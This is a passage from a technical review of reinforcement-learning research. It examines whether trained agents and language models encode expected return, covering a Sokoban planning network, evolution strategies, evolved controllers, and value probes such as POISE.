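Random vectors of similar size often worked too, though their success varied widely between sets. The probe vectors still did much better at every layer. Similar changes could also help the agent. Without extra time, it solved none of another 200 corridor levels, but inserting the right step into its plan let it solve levels that it otherwise failed.

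These levels were simple and made for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of attempts. Many failures came from directions that would have left the box stuck, and the figure rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any direction that avoided this. When they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed and followed a better one, so something in the network was evidently still comparing routes.

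### How routes grow and fail

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, then examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, which show where boxes or the agent will go. Most represent a single direction. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Changing the box channels directly let them make the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases.

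The current board explains little of the box channels' activity. A linear model given only the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and agent predicted it with a correlation of 21%. Adding the agent's future moves raised the correlation to 66%.

A route develops as follows:

1. The layers that read the image activate short segments leading away from each box and into each target.
2. Other weights copy each segment one square further. If a box will move right from one square, the "right" channel becomes active on the next square too. Separate weights extend routes backwards from the targets in the same way.
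3. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions, which lets a route turn when it can no longer continue straight.
4. Walls and targets send negative signals that stop the route from spreading through them.

Some path channels hold moves for about the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

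To find where the network stores its long-term plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the memory in selected channels with what the network would compute from the previous image alone. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6% when they did it to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because replacing the memory in a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

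The weights that extend a route can also erase it. In one large level, a route spreading back from a target reached a junction and continued straight, because the weights for straight lines are larger, until it hit a wall. The activation there became strongly negative, and the negative signal spread back along the route and weakened the straight option at the junction. The route then followed the other branch to the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and extended it through the wall.

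They repeated this test in 512 levels, choosing moments when part of a route had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions. The test measured the route inside the network, not the agent's next move. Together with the experiments that redirected boxes, it connects activation strength to behaviour.

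### How one route wins

When a box has two workable routes, both can be active at first. In the trained network's short-term channels, each direction strengthens itself (with an average weight of roughly 0.5) and inhibits the other directions on the same square (roughly 0.2).

A simplified calculation shows what this does. Suppose that "down" has a strength of 1.00 on the box's square and "right" has 0.90, and that each direction's new strength is half its old strength minus a fifth of the other's old strength. After one update the strengths are 0.32 and 0.25. After three they are 0.043 and 0.009, so "down" has gone from 11% stronger to about five times as strong. In the real network, other inputs keep the winning route active, and the activation functions sharpen the contrast. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes,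 both stayed active.

### Plan strength and expected return

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which is a reasonable description of their role. Activation strength scores possible plans in the DRC, as a value function does in a conventional search program. In both, bad outcomes lower the scores of the moves that lead to them, and the system follows the plan with the best score.

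One of their own experiments suggests that the strengths don't measure expected return. They built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and started the network with both routes drawn to within two squares of completion. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, which had a stronger activation because its last part was easier to extend. When they instead left the longer route three squares from completion and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

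The two routes differ considerably in return. Suppose that the box is the last one and that every step is a push. With n steps left, the return is

G = 11γⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

The 11 combines the rewards for placing the box and completing the level. With the training discount factor of 0.97, G is 8.5 for the 7-step route and 6.5 for the 13-step route. An evaluation that tracked return would have scored the short route higher in both versions of the experiment.

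The network usually chooses the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed, and the first to connect suppresses the other. The researchers separated the order of arrival from length by giving the longer route a head start. They also report that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses in ways that don't correspond to the best plan.

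The competition between directions also removes much of what a state value would measure. In the simplified calculation, each update shrinks the sum of the two strengths to 30% of its previous size but their difference only to 70%, so what the two options share fades faster than the difference between them. The strengths resemble advantages in this respect, but they aren't strictly advantages, because the gap between them doesn't correspond to a difference in return. In the experiment with the head start, even their order was wrong.

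A closer match is the objection reviewers raised in the striatum debate, that a learner can store a strength for each action without estimating its value. Unlike such simple learners, the DRC works out the strengths anew for each puzzle, partly by following routes to their ends. The strengths also contain some absolute information. If every route for a box runs into a wall, they all weaken, so they reflect the box's prospects as well as the choice between directions.

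One of the agent's habits does seem to depend on how well its planning is going overall. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that its decoded plans were worse at the start of these circles (an F1 score of 51%) than at comparable moments elsewhere (68%). Giving the agent six extra steps of computation, without the reward penalty, eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The circling could come from an internal estimate of the plan's quality, or simply because no route is strong enough to send the agent towards a box.

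The same study concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and comparing their values. But the later analysis of the weights found competing routes and a way of choosing between them. The conclusions differ partly because the earlier study used the critic's output as its label for value, and the strengths that determine which route the network chooses measure something else.

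Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal search. If it is one, its goal appears to be connecting boxes to targets rather than collecting reward itself. Bush and colleagues tested their network on levels without an agent, so nothing could move the boxes or earn reward for moving them. The network still represented routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the routes later disappeared.

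### What the value head reads

The policy and the critic share almost the whole network. The last layer's activations pass through a common layer of 256 units, and the action output and the value output each take a weighted sum of those units' activations. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested how well linear probes on the earlier activations could predict the critic's estimate.

| Input to the probe | R², depending on the layer |
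|---|---|
| All squares of the board | 97.7–99.7% |
| Average of each channel over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square at a time | 41.0–79.2% |

The middle row is the most informative. Averaging a channel over the board discards the positions of its active squares but roughly preserves their number. The researchers therefore suspect that the value probe counts the squares the agent will still step on. That count nearly determines the return, because Sokoban has no randomness and every step carries the same penalty. By the formula above, the return is 4.6 if the last box needs 20 more steps and 8.5 if it needs 7. The 2025 analysis suggests that the critic itself counts active squares in the path channels.

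If this is right, the value head and the policy both take input from the channels that contain the plan, but they use it differently. The policy follows the route with the strongest activation, while the value head lowers its estimate as the number of active squares grows. Strengthening a long route could therefore make the agent more likely to take it while lowering the estimated return. The estimate would be a by-product of the plan, computed after the routes have competed, and would play no part in choosing between them.

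The evidence for this account is incomplete. The researchers inferred the counting from the success of the probes and did not trace it through the weights of the value head. They also tested whether the probes for box and agent directions could change behaviour, but report no such test for the value probe. One channel of the last layer may carry a more direct signal. Its activation at a particular square stays negative for the first half of an episode and then rises steadily. Taufeeque and colleagues note that it might track value or merely the number of steps taken, the same ambiguity that affects slowly changing neurons.

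### Training the network without a value gradient

As with the shared trunks in Procgen, the critic's loss shaped all the features the policy uses. A critic that counts squares benefits from path channels that are clearly on or off, so its gradients may have made the plan easier to read or helped it form. Representing routes is also useful to the policy itself, since it must avoid pushes that ruin the level.

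The existing comparisons cannot separate these influences. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and similar extension weights in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points, but these had the same critic. The 2024 study found that a network without memory also encoded future box moves, with an F1 score of 84.5%, but it had a critic too. The competition between directions appeared within the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, but this timing doesn't show which loss produced it.

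A direct test would be to retrain the DRC with a separate critic network, or with a stop-gradient between the value head and the rest. Researchers could then look for path channels with the automated method that Taufeeque and colleagues used on their four extra networks. If the channels, the backtracking and the competition all reappeared, the policy's own objective would be enough to produce an internal evaluation. If they didn't, or the plans became much shorter, the critic's gradients would have been important. But the new agent might also differ because it is worse at Sokoban, so a fair comparison would use versions of the two agents that solve the same number of levels.

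A separate critic would still influence training through the advantages. That influence is also easy to remove in Sokoban. The agent can attempt the same level many times, so the mean return across those attempts could replace the critic, as in GRPO.

Return would probably still be decodable then, because any network that represents its whole route to the end of a level also represents roughly how many steps are left, and a probe can estimate return well from that. A high probe score on the retrained network would therefore not show that it had learned to estimate return separately from planning. To test whether the policy uses the estimate, researchers would have to change the encoded return without changing the encoded routes. If this changed how long the agent circles before its first push, it would suggest that the policy uses the estimate.

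## Evolution strategies and plain policy gradients

An update that replaces the critic with an average over several attempts, as one could do in Sokoban, still credits particular actions in particular states. Evolution strategies (ES) treat the policy as a list of weights and each episode as a single test of the whole list, so they don't credit individual actions. Policies trained this way show how much a network can achieve without a critic, and some are too simple to contain a value estimate.

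### One number per episode

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used ES to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the policy's weights θ and add random noise σεᵢ to each copy, where εᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise.
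2. Run each copy for a whole episode and record its total reward, Fᵢ.
3. Move the original weights toward the perturbations, each in proportion to its total reward:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Salimans and colleagues tested every perturbation together with its mirror image, −ε, to reduce noise. Suppose a policy has two weights, currently 0.50 and −0.20, and that σ is 0.1 and α is 0.004. Two mirrored pairs give these results:

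| Perturbation ε | Total reward F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 12 | (12, 6) |
| (−1, −0.5) | 8 | (−8, −4) |
| (−0.5, 1) | 10 | (−5, 10) |
| (0.5, −1) | 11 | (5.5, −11) |

The last column sums to (4.5, 1). Dividing by nσ, which is 0.4, and multiplying by α gives a step of (0.045, 0.01), so the new weights are 0.545 and −0.19. If every total had been 1,000 higher, the step would have been the same, because each pair contributes only the difference between its two totals. The overall level of return has no effect on the weights, as with a well-chosen baseline in REINFORCE.

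The ES update also contains no states or actions. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient at each step by a return, which connects rewards to what the network did in each state. If a robot recovers from a stumble and then walks into a wall, ES uses only one number for the whole episode, so training never attaches a return to the moment of the stumble. Salimans and colleagues consider this an advantage in long tasks, because the variance of the REINFORCE gradient grows almost in proportion to episode length, while the corresponding term in ES does not depend on episode length. They recommend ES where actions have long-lasting effects and no good value estimates are available.

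"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" reports that Atari agents trained for one hour with evolution strategies (ES) did better than A3C, an actor-critic method, on 23 games and worse on 28, with about the same total computation. So a policy can play many of these games at a similar level without a critic. But the scores alone don't rule out an internal value estimate, because the networks had hidden layers that could compute one, and ES would favour it if it raised the total reward.

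### Policies with no hidden layer

A linear policy computes only an action, so it cannot hold a separate estimate of expected return. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained such policies with a method closely related to ES. Like ES, it compares mirrored perturbations, but it uses only the most successful directions and divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy is a single matrix M, which is multiplied by the normalized measurements of the robot's state at each time step to get the action.

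They tested it on the standard locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where it learned from as little data as the best existing methods. On the hardest task, a humanoid, it found policies with average rewards of over 11,500, the highest reported at the time. Those policies have no hidden layers, so if a probe can predict return from one of them, the information must be in the robot's state or in the action itself.

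Mania and colleagues also tested their method on the linear quadratic regulator, a classical control problem in which the best policy is linear. A one-dimensional case shows how return can be decoded from a policy that doesn't estimate it. Suppose an object at position x moves to x + u, where u is the action, and each step costs x² + u². With no discounting, the best policy is u = −0.618x and the total future cost is 1.618x². At positions 2 and −2, the actions are −1.24 and 1.24, but the return is −6.47 at both.

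If the object is equally likely to be on either side of zero, a linear probe that predicts the return from the action has an R² of zero, while a probe that can square the action predicts the return perfectly. But the policy is a single multiplication, so it would be odd to say it estimates value.

This settles the question of necessity only for tasks of this kind. The walking robots earn reward at every step, so a slightly better gait produces a slightly higher total, and the policy receives the positions and speeds of its joints directly. It never has to decide whether to abandon one plan for another. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey by Recht, suggests that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning reasonable ways to walk. The method was also unreliable, since with some random seeds it found policies that earned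 much less.

### The World Models controller

Driving from camera images is a harder test, because a linear function of raw pixels would be a poor driver. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided the problem between three components:

- a visual network with about 4.3 million parameters, which compresses each image into 32 numbers
- a memory network with about 420,000 parameters, which predicts the next compressed image and has 256 hidden units
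- a controller, which turns those 288 numbers into steering, acceleration and braking

The controller is a single linear layer with 288 weights and one constant for each of its three outputs, or 867 parameters in total. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with CMA-ES, a version of ES that adapts the shape of its noise. On randomly generated tracks it scored 906 ± 21, above the 900 needed to solve the task.

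The other two networks had already learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, without any rewards. Only the controller's 867 parameters depended on reward, and the controller is a single layer with no hidden units.

However, much of the agent's performance depended on the memory. A linear controller that received only the current image code scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled on corners. Adding a hidden layer raised this to 788 ± 141. Calling the successful agent a linear policy, in the sense that the walking robots' policies were linear, would therefore be misleading. Return may well be decodable from the 256 memory units, since they contain information about what lies ahead on the track. If so, that encoding of return would have come from learning to predict images.

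The memory may not even need training. The blog post *world models* describes a replication that scored 860 ± 120 with a trained memory and 870 ± 120 with a memory left at its random initial weights. Its explanation is that a single image doesn't show the car's speed, but a random recurrent network retains enough of the preceding images to supply it. The replication still used a trained visual network. This is another reason to include an untrained network with memory among the controls.

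### Evolved networks with memory

Risi and Stanley (2020), in *Deep Innovation Protection*, trained all three components of a similar agent together with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the more successful networks in a population. Their main task was a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every frame it survives, up to 2,100, so the return is the number of frames it has left. The agents survived for 824 frames on average, although no part of the network had learned to reconstruct images or predict the next one.

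To see what the memory contained, Risi and Stanley averaged the activations of its 256 units at each frame and compared that average with the average over all frames. The difference was large when a fireball was on course to hit the agent, but the mere presence of fireballs had little effect. The response is therefore close to a signal of low expected return.

Risi and Stanley's two examples, however, suggest that the memory may encode something other than expected return. In one, the agent has time to dodge, and in the other it is too late and the fireball hits. The expected return should be high in the first case and almost zero in the second, but they interpret the memory in both cases as predicting whether a fireball would hit the agent at its current position. That signal could mean only that the agent needs to move. The memory states also fell into two groups, one for moving left and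 one for moving right, so they contain information about the action too. Risi and Stanley did not fit a probe for return or compare the trained memory with a random one.

In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020) evolved agents for mazes in which the rewarded location changes without warning. The agents never received the reward as an input. Only the evolutionary algorithm used it, to select among them. Some evolved networks nevertheless had neurons that responded to the sight of the goal. Those neurons detect a reward the agent has reached, whereas an estimate of expected return would also have to distinguish good from bad positions earlier in the maze.

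The best evidence that an evolved network can use something like a value estimate comes from a memory test. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) evolved small networks to remember one of five patterns through a delay. On two-thirds of trials, the network could then decline the test for a sure reward of 0.3. If it took the test, it earned 1 for identifying the pattern and nothing for a mistake, so declining was the better choice when its chance of success was below 30%.

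For one of the patterns, after a long delay, the evolved network took 27% of the optional tests and got 83.5% of them right. On the tests it declined, it would have been right only 17.5% of the time. Its average reward on these trials was 0.27 × 0.835 + 0.73 × 0.3, or 0.44. Always taking the test would have earned about 0.36, and always declining 0.30.

Yamato and colleagues found that the network stores the pattern by changing its own connection weights during the trial. When the network has to choose, a constant input passes through those connections. If the weights have changed too much since the network stored the pattern, the total input to one neuron becomes negative. That neuron then alters the connections to the output for declining, and the network declines.

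The network thus bases its actions on an internal quantity that predicts its reward, although no training signal labelled that quantity. But the neuron detects damage to the network's memory, which affects return only because this task rewards remembering. The selection pressure was also direct, since networks that declined at the right moments earned more. Most tasks don't offer the option to decline, and the result doesn't show that a network would develop a similar signal without it.

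### A value network that only reads the policy

Policy gradients give a network more detailed feedback than ES does. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) used REINFORCE to train recurrent networks on tasks that neuroscientists give to monkeys. A decision network, usually with 100 units, received the stimuli and chose the actions. A second recurrent network, the value network, used the decision network's activity and actions to predict the reward still to come, and this prediction served as the baseline.

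In Song and colleagues' equations, the value network's prediction error changes only that network's own weights. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient, though they don't mention one. The decision network follows only the REINFORCE gradient and any regularization terms, so the value network is a probe fitted during training. Song and colleagues describe value information as "implicitly contained in the policy" and the value network as a way of reading it out.

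The baseline network differs from an ordinary probe in two respects. First, its predictions affect the decision network's updates, so it helps shape the activity it reads. Learning sometimes succeeded without it, but much less reliably. (*Neural networks subtract and conquer* describes similar work by Miconi, who also found a baseline essential but assumed that a suitable reward prediction was available.) Second, it receives the chosen action as input, which breaks the condition that a baseline must not depend on the action. If it predicted the return of every action perfectly, the difference between return and baseline would always be zero and the policy would stop improving, however bad it was. Song and colleagues noted this risk but did not encounter it.

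In the simplest task, the network receives noisy evidence for "left" and "right" and must wait for a signal before choosing. A correct choice earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and responding early earns −1. The value network's output started at the same level on every trial, then separated according to difficulty as the evidence came in. Activity in the decision network's units instead tracked the signed evidence, rising for one direction and falling for the other.

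As with the linear regulator, the policy needs the sign of the evidence, but the value depends on its size, because stronger evidence in either direction makes a correct choice more likely. Suppose the accumulated evidence is equally likely to be −2, 0 or +2, with chances of success of 90%, 50% and 90%. The best linear prediction from the signed evidence is 77% every time, for an R² of zero. Predicting the return requires something like an absolute value, which Song and colleagues say the value network computes.

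For some of the simpler tasks, they could replace the value network with a linear readout of the decision network's activity and actions, and training took only slightly longer. The readout may not have predicted return accurately, though, since a rough baseline can be enough for learning. They did not test a value network attached to an untrained decision network. This control might have done surprisingly well, because random recurrent units pass on much of their input and the value network can accumulate it in its own memory.

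A harder version of the task tests whether the policy itself uses such information. On a random half of the trials, a sure option worth 0.7 times the reward for a correct answer appeared after the stimulus ended. A network that maximizes reward should take this option when its chance of being correct is below 70%. The trained network chose it more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it declined the option, it was more accurate than on trials of the same difficulty without the option. Its choice therefore depended on the particular evidence in that trial, as well as on the trial's difficulty.

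This is the kind of decision in which V should matter, and the network learned it without a value gradient. But it may not have computed a probability of success. It could have chosen "right" when the signed evidence was above some threshold, "left" when it was below the opposite threshold, and the sure option in between. The unit that Song and colleagues plotted had an intermediate firing rate when the network took the sure option, as this explanation predicts. A better test would vary the sure reward from trial to trial and show the network the amount. Two fixed thresholds would not be enough for that task, and the network would have to compare its prospects with the offer.

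They also trained networks to choose between amounts of two juices, and found units tuned to the value of an offer or of the chosen juice, much like neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex. Those units were in the value network, which was trained to predict reward, so they provide little evidence about the policy. The more recent networks in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* produce the policy and value outputs from the same recurrent units, which makes it harder to tell where any value tuning comes from.

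### Evolution strategies for language models

Until recently, researchers mostly applied ES to networks with at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to train all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They perturbed each model only 30 times per round, and every perturbed copy received one reward score. The copies always chose the most probable next token, so all differences in score came from the changes to the weights.

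Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, improved from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES, compared with 20.1% after PPO and 32.5% after GRPO. The gap between ES and GRPO was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over five models of 72.07% for plain ES, 73.26% for GRPO and 73.53% for its own version of ES, which gives more weight to difficult questions.

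Salimans and colleagues assumed that evolution strategies (ES) could make progress only if some perturbed copies did better than the original. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can keep improving even when every copy does worse than the original. For example, if the model scores 10 and two opposite perturbations score 9 and 7, the update moves toward the one that scored 9. A smaller step in that direction may raise the model's score even though the full perturbation lowered it.

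Other work has reduced the computation ES needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) replaces each layer's full noise matrix with a product of two thin matrices. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) halved the number of evaluations per perturbation and tested their version on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

These models can't clearly show whether ES creates a value estimate, because pretraining may already have supplied one. ES can strengthen such information when the reward depends on it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew each answer. The researchers gave one point for a correct answer and another if the model's "yes" or "no" matched its performance. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a question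 is the chance of answering it correctly.

They measured the result with d′, which compares how often the model claims to know the answer to questions it gets right and to questions it gets wrong. It is zero if the two rates are equal. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. Their figures imply that the original model claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, and that these rates rose to 71% and 31% after training. The improvement extended to other datasets, other languages and invented facts that the model had learned beforehand.

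The original models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" already contained some information about whether the models would be correct, so ES did not have to create it. Park and colleagues rewarded the models for accurate reports and measured those reports. When the reward depends only on the answer, as in Countdown, ES might leave the model's internal estimate of success unchanged, improve it or damage it. Damage is a realistic possibility, since *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that ES changed the weights much more than GRPO did and that the models lost some of their earlier abilities.

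### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have probed the activations of an evolved or ES-trained network for expected return, but researchers have analyzed such networks in similar ways. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) decoded a robot's position from 50 evolved neurons, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* disturbed parts of an evolved Space Invaders network to measure their effects on its play.

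The experiment would train copies of one recurrent network design using ES, REINFORCE with a constant baseline, and PPO with either shared or separate networks for the policy and critic. The researchers should compare versions with the same average score so that differences in skill don't affect the results. The task should leave something important out of the current observation and offer a guaranteed reward for giving up, with the amount varying between episodes.

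Each policy visits different states, which complicated the comparison in Procgen. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a simulator to save a common set of states, feeding every network the observations that led up to each one, and letting each policy continue from there many times. Averaging the returns would give an accurate V for every policy in the same states. Researchers could then fit linear and nonlinear probes to the activations and compare them with probes on the observation history, an untrained copy of the network, and the action outputs alone.

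If the ES-trained network clearly beat these controls, the ability to estimate return would have developed without any update that connected rewards to states. If only the REINFORCE and PPO networks beat them, the ability would probably depend on crediting individual actions. If only the shared PPO network did, that would suggest the critic's gradients were responsible. To test whether a policy uses the estimate, researchers could raise or lower it along the probe's direction, check whether the reward needed to make the policy quit rises or falls, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

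For language models, researchers could use the kind of probe in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which predicts the final reward from the hidden state at each token. They would fit it separately before and after ES training on a task like Countdown, because the large weight changes from ES could move the information to a different direction in the activations. They should give both versions of the model the same partial solutions and sample new completions from each to measure its current chance of success. An improvement in the probe's accuracy would then reflect a change in what the model encodes, not just in the solutions it writes.

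## Language models trained with group baselines

As with ES, the question for GRPO is what happens during training to an estimate of success that a language model may already have from pretraining. In nearly all of these experiments, a correct answer again earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of a prompt is the model's chance of answering it correctly. Partway through an answer, the value is the chance of success from that point on.

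### POISE

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation (POISE), a training method built on the assumption that the policy already contains this estimate.

It addresses a weakness of GRPO. If an update has room for 512 answers and GRPO samples eight per prompt, the update covers only 64 prompts. For a total of B answers with m answers per prompt, and a fixed baseline for each prompt, the noise in the policy gradient (its covariance) is

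Cov = Σ_w / B + (m / B) · Σ_b

Here Σ_w measures how much the gradient varies among answers to the same prompt, and Σ_b measures how much its average varies between prompts. Going from one answer per prompt to eight multiplies the Σ_b term by eight and leaves the Σ_w term unchanged. One answer per prompt would therefore be best, but a single answer has no group mean to use as a baseline.

POISE samples two answers per prompt and takes the baseline from a linear probe on the policy's own activations. For Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, the probe's input consists of 5,123 numbers:

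- the activations of layer 19, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt (2,560 numbers)
- the same activations averaged over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning (2,560 numbers)
- the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the whole output, the reasoning and the final answer (3 numbers)

Entropy measures how unsure the model is about the next token, and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The training program refits the probe at every step on recent answers. As with the value network of Song and colleagues, the probe's errors never change the policy's weights.

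### Why each baseline comes from another answer

The probe has to predict the value of the prompt, but part of its input comes from one particular answer. If that answer's own reward were part of the target, the probe could improve by grading the answer. Choi and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-out target, the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. For K answers with rewards r, the target for answer i is

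V̂₋ᵢ = (sum of all rewards except rᵢ) / (K − 1)

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the target for the wrong answer is the mean of the other three rewards, which is 1, and the target for each correct answer is 2/3. With only two answers per prompt, as in POISE training, the target is the other answer's reward. A single 0 or 1 is a very noisy label, but over many prompts these labels average out to the value.

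A similar problem arises when the probe supplies the baseline. A baseline must not depend on the action, but here the action is the whole answer, and the probe's prediction uses activations recorded during that answer. POISE therefore computes the baseline for each of two answers from the activations recorded during the other.

Suppose the probe predicts 0.8 after a confident answer and 0.4 after a hesitant one. If the baseline for each answer were its own prediction, a correct confident answer would have an advantage of 0.2 and a correct hesitant one would have 0.6. The update would reinforce the hesitant answer more, even though both were right. With the swap, both answers are compared with the same mixture of baselines, so their average advantages are equal.

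When Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math alone, its average score on seven sets of competition problems rose from 25.8% to 50.1% with POISE, but only to 40.7% when each answer supplied its own baseline.

### Comparing the probe with a critic

Before using the probe in training, Choi and colleagues compared it with a critic that started as a copy of the policy. They trained all the critic's weights to predict success, except with the largest policy (120 billion parameters), where they trained only a small set of added weights. Both the probe and the critic learned from the same 4,096 examples. The researchers then measured how well each predicted the policy's average reward over eight answers to new prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the correlations and average errors were as follows.

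| Task | Critic, correlation | Probe, correlation | Critic, error | Probe, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (DAPO-Math) | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.262 | 0.141 |
| Math (DeepScaleR) | 0.384 | 0.609 | 0.393 | 0.231 |
| Coding | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| Tool calling | 0.440 | 0.840 | 0.303 | 0.188 |
| Instruction following | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.350 | 0.195 |

Across four policies and five datasets, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 comparisons and the lower error in 16.

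However, the critic read only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a complete answer. Someone who has seen the model get stuck on a problem can guess that it will probably get stuck on it again. In a separate test on math problems, Choi and colleagues gave the probe one kind of input at a time.

| Input to the probe | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.494 | 0.251 |
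| Activations on the prompt | 0.569 | 0.234 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.780 | 0.152 |
| Activations on the reasoning | 0.821 | 0.132 |
| Prompt, reasoning and entropy together | 0.834 | 0.124 |

The probe's correlation was 0.569 with the prompt alone, below the critic's 0.676 on the same kind of problem. The two figures come from slightly different experiments, but the probe's advantage evidently depends on reading an answer. The critic was also at a disadvantage because 4,096 examples are few for a network with billions of trainable weights. Its correlation of 0.056 on coding suggests it hardly learned the task.

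The entropy result matters more for the question of what the policy encodes. Entropy is a function of the model's output probabilities, so this result shows how well action probabilities alone predict return, a control that the Pong and striatum studies lacked. Three averages of entropy account for about 61% of the variation in success rates (0.780 squared), and adding more than 5,000 activations raises this to only about 70%. The choice of layer also made little difference. The full probe had a correlation of 0.807 even with activations from layer 1, which has done very little processing. Much of what the probe uses is therefore simple information about how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are and perhaps which words it has just written. Choi and colleagues don't report a probe on the words of the answer alone, which would show how much the activations add to the text.

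### Training with the probe

In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of math, code, science, logic, simulation and table problems. They compared POISE with PPO, which had a separate critic as large as the policy, and with two methods that have no critic, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO uses the other answer's reward directly as the baseline. DAPO is a version of GRPO that skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The table gives the average score on 17 benchmarks.

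| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

A linear readout of the policy thus worked at least as well as a second network of the same size. But these scores are weak evidence that the readout is accurate, because RLOO finished less than two points behind POISE using a single 0 or 1 as its baseline, which is a very crude estimate of value.

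The probe's accuracy during training is more informative. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues sampled eight new answers to each validation prompt and compared the average reward with the probe's prediction. For Qwen3-4B, the error and the correlation stayed about the same throughout, while the average reward on training prompts rose from roughly 0.45 to 0.65. So the policy still encoded expected return after changing substantially, although no value gradient trained it to do so. The way it encoded expected return may have changed, because the probe was refitted at every step and could adapt.

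POISE also does not show whether the policy uses the estimate. The training program uses the probe's output to adjust the weights, but nothing uses that output once the model is deployed. A model can continue a failing attempt even while a probe on its activations predicts failure.

### Predicting success from 1% of the activations

POISE reads every coordinate of a layer, meaning every number in its activation vector. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports that far fewer are enough to predict the final reward. The researchers trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to make this prediction from one layer's activations. They trained it as PPO trains a critic, using the probe's later predictions as targets for its earlier ones. They then ranked the coordinates by the size of the weights connecting them to the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones.

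They measured the probe's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will answer correctly than to one the model will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC stayed roughly level as they removed up to 99% of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons", after brain cells whose activity reflects the value of an option.

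The probe's predictions were modest before the models began answering, with an AUC that averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, even with the number of coordinates chosen to give the best result. Question length alone gave an AUC of 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. At the last token of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

A few coordinates can be enough to predict success, which is unsurprising because the chance of success is a single number. The pruning test doesn't show that the other coordinates lack this information. Many of them may carry overlapping information, so a different 1% of coordinates might predict success almost as well.

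### Zeroing the value coordinates

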